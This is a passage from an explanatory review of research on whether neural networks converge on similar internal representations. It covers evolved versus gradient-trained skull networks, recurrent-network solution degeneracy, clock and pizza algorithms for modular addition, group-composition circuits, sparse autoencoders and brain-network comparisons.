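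Shared starting weights are not enough to produce the effect, since Nief and colleagues did not see it in Llama 3.1 even though teacher and student were the same model. Their explanation may not apply to the commercial OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

The trait's failure to pass to other models still counts against complete convergence. Differences in unit order alone can't explain it, because gradient training treats a reordered copy of a network the same way as the original, so the copy should pick up the trait just as easily. But different models also differ in their outputs, including the numbers they would have written themselves, so the failure can't be attributed specifically to internal differences that don't show up in behaviour.

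This result is also compatible with models sharing a coarse geometry. One proposed explanation is that making a model more likely to produce certain numbers also makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated words. Predicting text well doesn't require a link between 738 and owls, so a task could determine how a model arranges its representations of animals while such links still depend on accidents of training. The experiments compare models with the same or different starting weights but don't compare weaker models with stronger ones, so they don't show whether accidental links become rarer or more alike across models as capability grows.

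## Controlled training runs that end in equal performance

Surveys of released models can't isolate what makes networks alike, because the models differ in too many ways at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose one task, vary one thing about how networks learn it, and compare the internals of networks that end up performing equally well. If the internals still differ, the task did not fully determine them.

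### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input in its task. Each hidden unit also has an activation at every pixel, so one can draw its activations as a picture too.

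The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked their favourites from 15 pictures at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and combined the networks that generated those favourites, sometimes adding units or connections. The process had no fixed target. In one lineage, the pictures became symmetric early on, later looked something like a face, and ended as a skull.

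Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then made a second network by replacing the weights with random ones and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Its picture looks identical to the evolved network's.

The pictures of the units look completely different in the two networks. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face become symmetric only at the output layer, and many units show irregular, fine-grained patterns that look nothing like a skull.

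Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with separate mechanisms, such as one for each half of a face. It is entangled if things that should vary independently share a mechanism. In a network trained to draw an apple, for example, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The opposite is a unified, factored representation. The "fractured entangled representation hypothesis" is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fracture and entanglement, possibly even in large models that perform very well.

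Kumar and colleagues' main test is the weight sweep, in which they gradually change one weight, hold the others fixed and redraw the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the skull and break its symmetry. They chose which sweeps to print but released all of them.

The trained network's units might look disorderly only because its representation is rotated, like network C's in the opening section. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the trained network's activations along their main directions of variation, but they looked only slightly more orderly. They also swept the weights in random directions, so the test would not favour particular axes. The evolved network's picture still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's still became distorted.

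In 2011 Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and got networks with many more units and connections than the original networks. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the lack of a target mattered more than the algorithm.

One objection is that drawing one small picture is an easy task. The contravariance principle predicts that easy tasks have many different solutions, so two different skull networks are consistent with it. A network that had to draw a million skulls might do much better if it represented symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks on two, four, eight or far more skulls to see whether the representation becomes unified, but they did not run this experiment.

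They do discuss an example from language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong in all three attempts when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got it right for every kind of object. It might have one procedure for adding, or several that all work, and we can't tell which from its answers.

The skull networks are a clear counterexample to the idea that equal outputs imply similar internals, because their outputs match on practically every input in the task. They do not contradict the zippering theorem, because it covers minimal networks made of ReLU or softplus units, and these networks mix several kinds of unit, including sine and Gaussian ones. They also do not show whether differences in internals shrink as networks become more capable.

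### Whether the hidden difference matters

Two networks that draw the same picture might still respond differently to further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this by training networks that draw a skull on only part of the picture. The target moved in small steps from a closed mouth to an open one and back, for 30 cycles. They then checked the rest of the face. It stayed largely intact in the evolved network, but the gradient-trained network's face gradually broke up, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched over depth, width, type of unit and learning rule for the version that forgot least.

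The open-mouth pictures came from varying one of the evolved network's own weights, which could have favoured that network in the comparison. But that weight was not among those that changed most during the extra training. The evolved network also forgot less when an image-editing model supplied the targets, although not every such target worked equally well. Both networks forgot a great deal when the new target had a large X painted on one side of the skull, so the evolved network's advantage depends on changes that suit its organization.

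Lehman and Stanley then added spare units to the evolved networks. The new units' outgoing weights started near zero, so the pictures did not change at first. In every picture task, the more units they added, the more the network forgot. They argue that training turned the spare units into new features that did not use the network's existing organization. This is some evidence against the capacity hypothesis, that larger networks are more likely to find the same best representation, although it concerns further training rather than training from scratch.

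Gradient descent can find more orderly solutions under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed one of each pair of nearly identical units from a trained network and then retrained it. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left units with clearer, more symmetric patterns.

To measure the effect, they changed each remaining weight in turn, asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object, and counted the share of weights that passed. Their method scored above zero on all three test pictures, while three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on all of them. For each picture, the score was highest at a particular intermediate depth. The measure is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

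Changing the training objective can also make a network's internals more regular. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network while a second learned to compress its activations, and rewarded the first for having activations that were easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular internals than an ordinary one, with nearly the same output. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve at least 99 percent of unseen problems with the extra reward as it did with weight decay alone.

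Strictly speaking, these two butterfly networks had different tasks, because the objective is part of the task. But the ordinary objective evidently did not determine how the internals were organized, and an explicit requirement, rather than better drawing, made that organization more regular.

Most of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers and from the same three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple). Three pictures are too few to show how often open-ended breeding produces orderly networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people, but it was meant to recreate the original conditions rather than the quality of the representations.

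### The same digits in a different order

The search methods that produced the two networks in the skull experiments differed, including in whether people guided them. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested a much smaller difference, the order of the training data. Each pair of small image networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same sequence of images of all ten digits.

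A pair counted as matched once both networks were at least 97 percent accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates. Mutlu measured the remaining internal difference as one minus the average CKA at two layers, so 0 means perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139.

More training did not remove the difference. In a separate set of five pairs, it was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000, though with only five pairs the rise could be chance. The effect doesn't depend on learning separate sets of digits, because it also appeared when both early phases included all ten digits, upright in one phase and turned by 90 degrees in the other.

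The two networks in a pair nevertheless held almost the same usable information. Mutlu froze them and trained a new linear classifier on a late layer of each. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers' accuracies differed by 0.09 percentage points on average. With 50 examples the gap was 0.58 points, so the information was slightly easier to extract from one network than the other when examples were scarce. The similar accuracies are compatible with the difference in CKA because a linear classifier can undo stretching and shearing that lower CKA.

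It is hard to say whether 0.139 is a large difference, because Mutlu gives no figure for pairs with the same history but different seeds. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the order of the data mattered more than chance.

The persistence may also come from the training set-up rather than the task. Mutlu used no weight decay, and the shared phase started from the weights left by the earlier phases. In Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders, runs without weight decay never lost the influence of their starting weights. Replacing ReLU with a version that keeps a slight slope for negative sums lowered Mutlu's figure after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, and it fell in all five pairs.

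After 10,000 shared updates, the two groups of networks averaged 98.6 and 98.5 percent accuracy, but paired networks gave different answers for 2.7 percent of images. That is close to the sum of the two error rates, so the paired networks seem to have made mostly different mistakes. Some of the internal difference could reflect these differences in output.

Small networks learning handwritten digits are a weak guide to large models, but the experiment shows that traces of what came before can remain after a long period of identical training.

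### Harder tasks and wider networks

A direct test of the convergence reading has to vary task difficulty or network size while keeping performance equal. Huang, Singh and colleagues did this with 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activations from each step into the next, so they trace a path over time.

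Huang and colleagues trained each network on one of four tasks: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, or tracking a position from speed and direction. In each condition, they trained 50 networks from different seeds and stopped at about the same training error. They then compared the networks in three ways.

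For the weights, they computed the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after finding the best reordering of the units. For the dynamics, they fitted a linear rule A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones, and measured how far apart two rules are after the best rotation or reflection C:

$$d(A_x,A_y)=\min_{C}\lVert A_x-CA_yC^{-1}\rVert_F$$

To test behaviour outside the training distribution, the researchers doubled the sequence length, or the delay in the pulse task, and measured how much the errors varied across the 50 networks.

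| What increased | Weights | Dynamics | Errors on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Further apart | More alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | Further apart | More alike | Less alike |
| Network width | Closer together | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties favouring sparse or simple weights | Closer together | More alike | More alike |

**Task complexity.** The main way of making a task harder was to add channels. This matches Cao and Yamins's definition of a harder task, because a network that can remember three signals can also remember two of them. Adding channels made the networks' dynamics more alike in all four tasks, as the contravariance principle predicts. In the pulse task, a longer delay or a second required output had the same effect.

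The networks' weights moved further apart at the same time. Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on harder tasks moved further from their random starting weights, which would scatter their final weights. In a later summary of the study, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) add that each solution to a harder task may occupy a thinner slice of the space of possible weights. The distance measure also increases if all the weights get larger, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the patterns of connection are less similar.

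Representation geometry followed neither trend consistently. When Huang and colleagues compared activations with a score based on canonical correlation, harder tasks did not reliably make the networks more alike. They argue that the score ignores the order of events in time, which a recurrent network's computation depends on. That is a fair reason to prefer the measure of dynamics here, but the best controlled support for the contravariance principle then does not extend to the kind of similarity that the Platonic hypothesis is about.

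Harder tasks may make networks alike partly because training reshapes the networks more, and not only because fewer solutions are possible, which is the reason Cao and Yamins give. A network can solve an easy task by leaving its random initial features almost unchanged and learning how to combine them. For a harder task, it has to build new features, which is called feature learning. Huang and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning without changing the task, and stronger feature learning also made the networks' dynamics more alike.

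Stronger feature learning made the networks' errors on longer sequences more varied, even though it made their dynamics on the training task more alike. Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. Networks with similar internals on the training distribution can therefore behave differently outside it. Two networks can also have the same average error but get different things wrong, so a narrow spread of errors does not mean that networks behave identically.

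**Network width.** Wider networks usually do less feature learning, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the training to hold the amount roughly constant. Wider networks then had dynamics more similar to one another in every task. Without the adjustment, this was still generally true, but in the memory task feature learning collapsed in the wider networks and their dynamics became more varied.

This is some of the cleanest evidence that size itself promotes convergence, at least from 64 to 256 units. It doesn't conflict with Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, in which extra width lowers the guaranteed minimum share of matching units, but not necessarily the actual share.

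The finding about weights is less secure. To compare networks of different widths, Huang and colleagues divided the distance between weight matrices by the number of weights. That ratio falls as networks get wider even if their weights have nothing in common. For unrelated random matrices at the scale of the starting weights, it would drop by about half or more as width increases from 64 to 256 units. A lower ratio therefore doesn't establish that wider networks learn more similar weights.

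### Solutions that training does not find on its own

When 50 networks share a feature, the task may have required it, or the training method may have made it more likely. Even with identical settings, training does not always lead to one solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) both describe repeated runs on one task that ended in qualitatively different solutions. But runs of a single training method produce only some of the solutions the task allows.

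Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A linear recurrent network receives a number and has to output it after a delay τ. If b contains the input weights, W the recurrent weights and c the output weights, the network succeeds whenever

$$c^{\top}e^{(W-I)\tau}\,b=1$$

where I is the identity matrix. A network with 100 units has 10,200 weights, and this is the only equation they have to satisfy.

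One solution holds the number in a single, slowly decaying pattern of activity until the output is due. Another passes it along a chain of different patterns and amplifies it along the way, so that activity peaks around the time of the output. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds something close to the single pattern, which needs only small weights. Penalizing the network's total activity instead of its weights favours the chain. Longer chains need less activity, and larger networks can use longer chains.

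The task is unusually permissive because it doesn't constrain the output at any other time. Still, anyone who trained many such networks in the standard way would find that they closely agreed, and could easily conclude that the task required a single persistent pattern.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looks for alternative solutions in more standard tasks. Its method trains one network, then trains another with a penalty if a linear map can predict its activity from the first network's, and so on. The later networks solved the same tasks with different geometry and dynamics. Networks trained in the usual way tend to store information in stable states of activity, whereas the alternatives stored it in patterns that changed continually. Some alternatives did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside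 the training distribution, so training doesn't always find the most capable solution.

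## Studies of the mechanisms networks learn

The recurrent networks that remembered a number in different ways were simple enough to analyse with algebra. With most networks, researchers have to work out what each part of the trained network does, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The field's "universality hypothesis" is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, where a circuit is a set of connected components that together do one recognizable job. This hypothesis applies the convergence reading to algorithms instead of geometry, and its most thorough tests use the very small task of adding hours on a clock.

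### Adding by rotation

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition and write 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this kind of addition on a clock with 59 hours. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes before 5, and scores each of the 59 possible answers.

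Nanda and colleagues had already found that such networks learn to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1.

A network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. Here 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1). Two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

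$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y=0.5\times 0-(-0.87)\times 1=0.87$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y=(-0.87)\times 0+0.5\times 1=0.5$$

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that point and the candidate's position, so the right answer scores 1. But 2 and 12 each score 0.87, and a little noise could put them ahead. Networks handle this by using several circles, each with a different angle per hour (its "frequency"), and adding up the scores. With 150 degrees per hour, for example, 10 is at 60 degrees and 3 is at 90, and their sum of 150 is again the position of 1.

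| Candidate answer | Circle with 30° per hour | Circle with 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer has grown from 0.13 to 1.

Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It has to multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, which a transformer's attention can do. They also trained networks whose attention could not adapt to the inputs, and these seemed to learn a different way to add.

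The second algorithm, the "pizza", first averages the two points. The average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1, but their average points the opposite way, at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30, so the answer is again 1. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step only by running every possible input through that part of the network, and did not explain how its units did the doubling.

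Averaging makes some sums harder than others. If w is the angle per hour, the two algorithms score a candidate answer c for the inputs a and b as follows:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 and 6 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, so 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles. A clock network with three circles still had perfect accuracy.

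The extra factor also lets an observer distinguish the algorithms by the networks' scores, though not by their chosen answers alone. In a pizza network with one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent.

Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as their width and attention strength varied. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither algorithm. These results seemed to be strong evidence against universality, given how easy the task was.

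### Two algorithms or one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which certain sets of remainders identify a number uniquely.

On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 is 1. If each hour is 120 degrees around a circle, the hours 1, 4, 7 and 10 land on the same point, so adding angles only narrows the sum to those four. If each hour is 90 degrees, 1, 5 and 9 share a point, so the sum must also be one of those three, which leaves only 1.

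A clock with 59 hours has no such exact groups, because 59 is prime. Each unit still responds to a range of hours that are near one another on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each circle narrows the answer to a range, and the right answer is where the ranges overlap.

They prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. By their formula, if the circles' frequencies are random and the right answer must have a 90 percent chance of winning by a tenth of the maximum score, five circles are enough for 59 hours and nine for 5,900. In the clock, pizza and simpler feedforward networks they trained, the number of circles did follow a logarithmic curve. In many of these networks, they could also replace units with fitted sine waves without lowering accuracy.

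These predictions matter because a general enough template would fit almost any network. McCracken and colleagues deliberately leave out of their template how a network computes each range, and compare the template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Some of the omitted details differ between architectures. In the deeper layers of transformers, many units respond to the sum a + b, as in the clock algorithm, while feedforward networks use separate waves for a and b in every layer.

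In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible but does not arise in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks, and examined the sums entering the first layer of units after attention, one circle at a time. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as they would if the network were averaging two points on a circle. The supposed clock network was therefore combining its inputs at this stage as a pizza network does. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern.

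The two kinds of network start alike, but the shared disc does not explain the difference that Zhong and colleagues had measured in the outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means the score for the right answer depends heavily on the distance between the inputs, their typical pizza network was at 0.17 and their typical clock network at 0.85.

Another architecture receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first. It kept both positions separate, in four dimensions, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same solution too, because adding the matching coordinates flattens the torus into the disc. This standard is looser than the ones used so far. A linear map can turn four dimensions into two but can't recover the four from the two, so a linear stitching layer should work only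 from the torus to the disc.

These networks are therefore the same at some levels of description and different at others. They give the same answers and narrow down the possible answers in the same general way. Their first layers have the same geometry in only some architectures, and the scores they give the right answer vary in different ways.

### Which circles a network uses

Two networks with the same architecture can also use different circles. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in networks with one hidden layer. Every unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies. During training, the frequency that starts strongest and has the best-aligned incoming and outgoing waves grows exponentially faster than the others, until it dominates the unit.

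The frequency a single unit learns depends on chance in the starting weights, but the mix of frequencies across the whole layer barely does. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 units on a 23-hour clock, which has 11 distinct frequencies, and all 11 appeared. With all of them present, the units' individual errors cancel out, as in a vote. If each unit were equally likely to learn any frequency, independently of the others, each frequency would get about 47 units, give or take 6 or 7. Two runs would therefore have nearly the same mix, even though a given unit would usually learn a different frequency in each. This fits the view of Simon and colleagues that a theory of deep learning should aim to predict coarse statistics, as physics does for a gas, and leave individual parts to interpretability.

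The mix is less predictable in networks that learn their own representation of the input numbers or have more than one hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues found that these networks use far fewer frequencies, a result the researchers cannot explain. Earlier studies typically found between three and seven frequencies. A 59-hour clock has 29 frequencies and therefore 118,755 possible sets of five, so two runs will seldom end up with the same set.

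Differences of this kind can make similarity scores misleading when they measure only geometry. Suppose two networks add hours on a circle, one using 30 degrees per hour and the other 150. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 12 are 11 and 1. In the second, they are 5 and 7. No hour has a nearest neighbour in common across the two networks, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score for k = 2 is zero, which is lower than the 0.18 expected by chance. Yet both networks carry out the same steps, and multiplying every hour by five turns one circle into the other.

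### Reordering objects

Addition on a clock is an example of a mathematical group, a collection of operations in which any two combine to make another. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, since doing one after another gives a third reordering. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine operations in seven groups.

Chughtai and colleagues' explanation generalizes the circles to irreducible representations of groups. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation in a group so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. For a clock, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and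 gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product.

They found these steps in every group and both architectures they tried, but the networks varied in which representations they learned. One representation of the 120 reorderings, the sign, is +1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Knowing the sign of the answer leaves 60 candidates, so a network must learn at least one other representation. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned the sign and a representation by four-by-four matrices, but some learned other representations, or more than two.

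Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for "weak" universality and against "strong" universality. The task determines the family of possible circuits, but which ones each network learns is somewhat arbitrary. Training does not simply select the most efficient circuits, either. Networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. This fits poorly with the capacity hypothesis, which depends on large networks finding the best representation.

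A later theorem explains part of this result. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, each unit almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. If the order of the operations doesn't matter, as in addition, the unit settles on the representation that dominates it at the start of training. The proof assumes one hidden layer, units that square their input, and training on every possible pair of group elements. For groups in general, researchers still learn which representations a network uses only by examining it after training (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

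Researchers have also disagreed about what these networks are doing. Stander and colleagues studied the same architecture and task as Chughtai and colleagues but concluded that the networks sort reorderings into cosets instead of multiplying matrices. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors. Both earlier teams had missed this structure, which accounts for much of what each had seen.

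Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For 45 percent of the networks trained on the 120 reorderings, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and it ran three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The new explanation may also be incomplete for the remaining networks. If two teams can attribute different algorithms to the same kind of network, finding different explanations for two networks is weak evidence that the networks differ.

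### Circuits in language models

Nobody has described all the mechanisms in a language model, so researchers look for the circuit behind one narrow behaviour. In a common test, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where it has to detect that John appears twice and answer "Mary". In 2024 Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for this and a few other tasks in Pythia models of different sizes. The same kinds of components had the same functions in each, although the specific attention heads involved could change during training.

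This is good evidence that larger models can use the same algorithm as smaller ones. But the Pythia models share their training text and basic design, so it doesn't show that capability made their circuits alike, or that an unrelated model would have the same circuits.

Comparing circuits also requires a reliable way to find them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested a standard automatic method that removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those that most affect the output. The task was simple copying, in which a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should predict D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training text and ran the search three times for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

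The circuits were less specialized than their connections made them look. Those for rare tokens were larger, and many connections appeared only for tokens of a certain frequency, but these connections helped with common and rare tokens alike. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition produced different circuits that did the same thing.

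Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. After confirming that the rules relied on different components, they applied the tests and found differences in both the connections and what the circuits did. Their failure to find such differences in the copying task is therefore informative, although they did not look for specialization within individual components.

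They suggest redundancy as the explanation. If information can travel by either of two routes, a search can remove one but must then keep the other, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which one it removes. They compared circuits only within each model, but the same problem would affect comparisons between models, because some of the mismatch would come from the search.

Méloux and colleagues had found in 2025 that the problem is not limited to any particular search method. They studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, several different circuits, and several interpretations of them, all met the field's current criteria. This could happen with the function XOR, for example, because it can be described as "either input, but not both" or as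 "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and both descriptions might match the same activations.

This weakens comparisons between networks, because two identical networks could receive different explanations, and two different networks could fit the same explanation if the criteria are loose enough. A more convincing comparison would collect all the valid explanations of each network and check whether the sets match, but so far this is feasible only for tiny networks.

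The evidence on models with different architectures is more about how many dimensions information takes up than about how the models use it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained classifiers to read facts such as a person's occupation from the activations of transformers and state-space models, while limiting the number of dimensions the classifiers could use. The classifiers needed about the same number for both architectures. Passing activations through a narrow bottleneck also damaged both architectures' predictions by similar amounts, except in the last state-space layer. Two models could match in both respects and still use different algorithms, so these results are compatible with universality but don't test it.

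### Features and the tools that find them

In many networks, a single unit responds to unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units. This works if most features are absent from most inputs, because the features then seldom interfere with one another.

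Researchers separate the features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations of the layer they are studying. The autoencoder has many more units than that layer, but only a few are active at a time. If this works, each unit should represent one feature.

In 2025, Anthropic used a similar method to compare how its models handle different languages. When given the same text in several languages, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. This suggests that a more capable network may replace several separate mechanisms with one general one, the opposite of the fractured representations in the skull networks. However, the study compared only two models, and it measured sharing within each one. Two large models could each have a single feature for "small" that serves every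 language and still differ in how they use it.

Comparing features between models is harder, because sparse autoencoders don't give a consistent list of features. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only the autoencoder's seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only around 30 percent of them, and this mismatch came entirely from the autoencoders. An overlap of 30 percent between two different models would therefore be no evidence that the models differed. Anthropic's comparison is less exposed to this problem, because Anthropic checked whether the same feature in a single list responded to several languages.

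Autoencoders can make networks look more different than they are, but so can comparing units directly. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider two networks that represent the same features but combine them differently in their units. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and the best-matching unit in the other responds equally to three, their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58. If one network combines features 1 and 2 in a unit while the other combines 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5. Comparing units would therefore show a moderate match at best, even though the features are identical.

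Longon and colleagues prove that perfect separation of the features would raise the score to 1 if the features are sparse enough and the packing is not too tangled. The proof assumes that both networks have the same features, so it can't show that real networks do.

Their experiments are more informative on that point. They trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units and reconstruct them. Nearly every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network, so the networks had packed their shared features differently. With 16 or 32 units, comparing autoencoder features instead of units raised the similarity score sharply. They used autoencoders with random weights as a control, to check that the rise did not come merely from having more dimensions and fewer active units.

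With 8 units, the score fell instead. Longon and colleagues suspect that these networks had too few features in common for separation to help. They had room for only some of the 64 features, and not always the same ones, whereas the networks with 32 units represented nearly all of them. In this toy task, greater capacity made the networks more alike in which features they represented, as the capacity hypothesis predicts, but how they packed those features into units still depended on the seed.

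The same approach also raised similarity in the deep layers of image networks that differed only in their random seed. This rise is more trustworthy than a low score would be, because autoencoders are unstable, and random disagreement between two of them should hide shared features rather than create them. But these networks all had the same design, so the experiment does not show whether more capable networks share more of their features.

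## Brains as independent solutions to the same tasks

Most of the networks compared so far learned by gradient descent, and many share designs that developers copied from one another. Brains offer a more independent comparison. Monkeys and image classifiers both have to recognize objects from patterns of light, but a monkey's visual system consists of living cells and did not learn from labelled photographs. If capable networks still come to resemble it, copied designs explain less of the resemblance. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare such a resemblance to that between the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, which evolved separately but both work like a camera.

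Brains and artificial networks are only partly independent solutions. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that the layered organization of sensory systems inspired the use of layered networks. But weak and strong networks share that origin, so it can't explain a resemblance to brains that grows with capability.

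### Predicting neurons from a network

In the most common method, researchers show the same pictures to a network and an animal, then fit a linear map from one layer's activations to the recorded responses. If each row of X holds the activations for one picture and the same row of Y holds the responses, they typically choose the map W that minimizes

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

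The first term measures the errors, and the second discourages large weights. Researchers then predict the responses to pictures they had left out, and the score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Neurons' responses to the same picture vary, so many studies divide the score by a noise ceiling, the highest score that this noise allows.

One standard test uses responses from 168 electrodes in monkeys' inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area involved in recognizing objects. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) fit the map on 90 percent of 2,560 pictures and test it on the rest. The map works much like a stitching connector, so a high score doesn't show that the network and the brain have the same distances between pictures.

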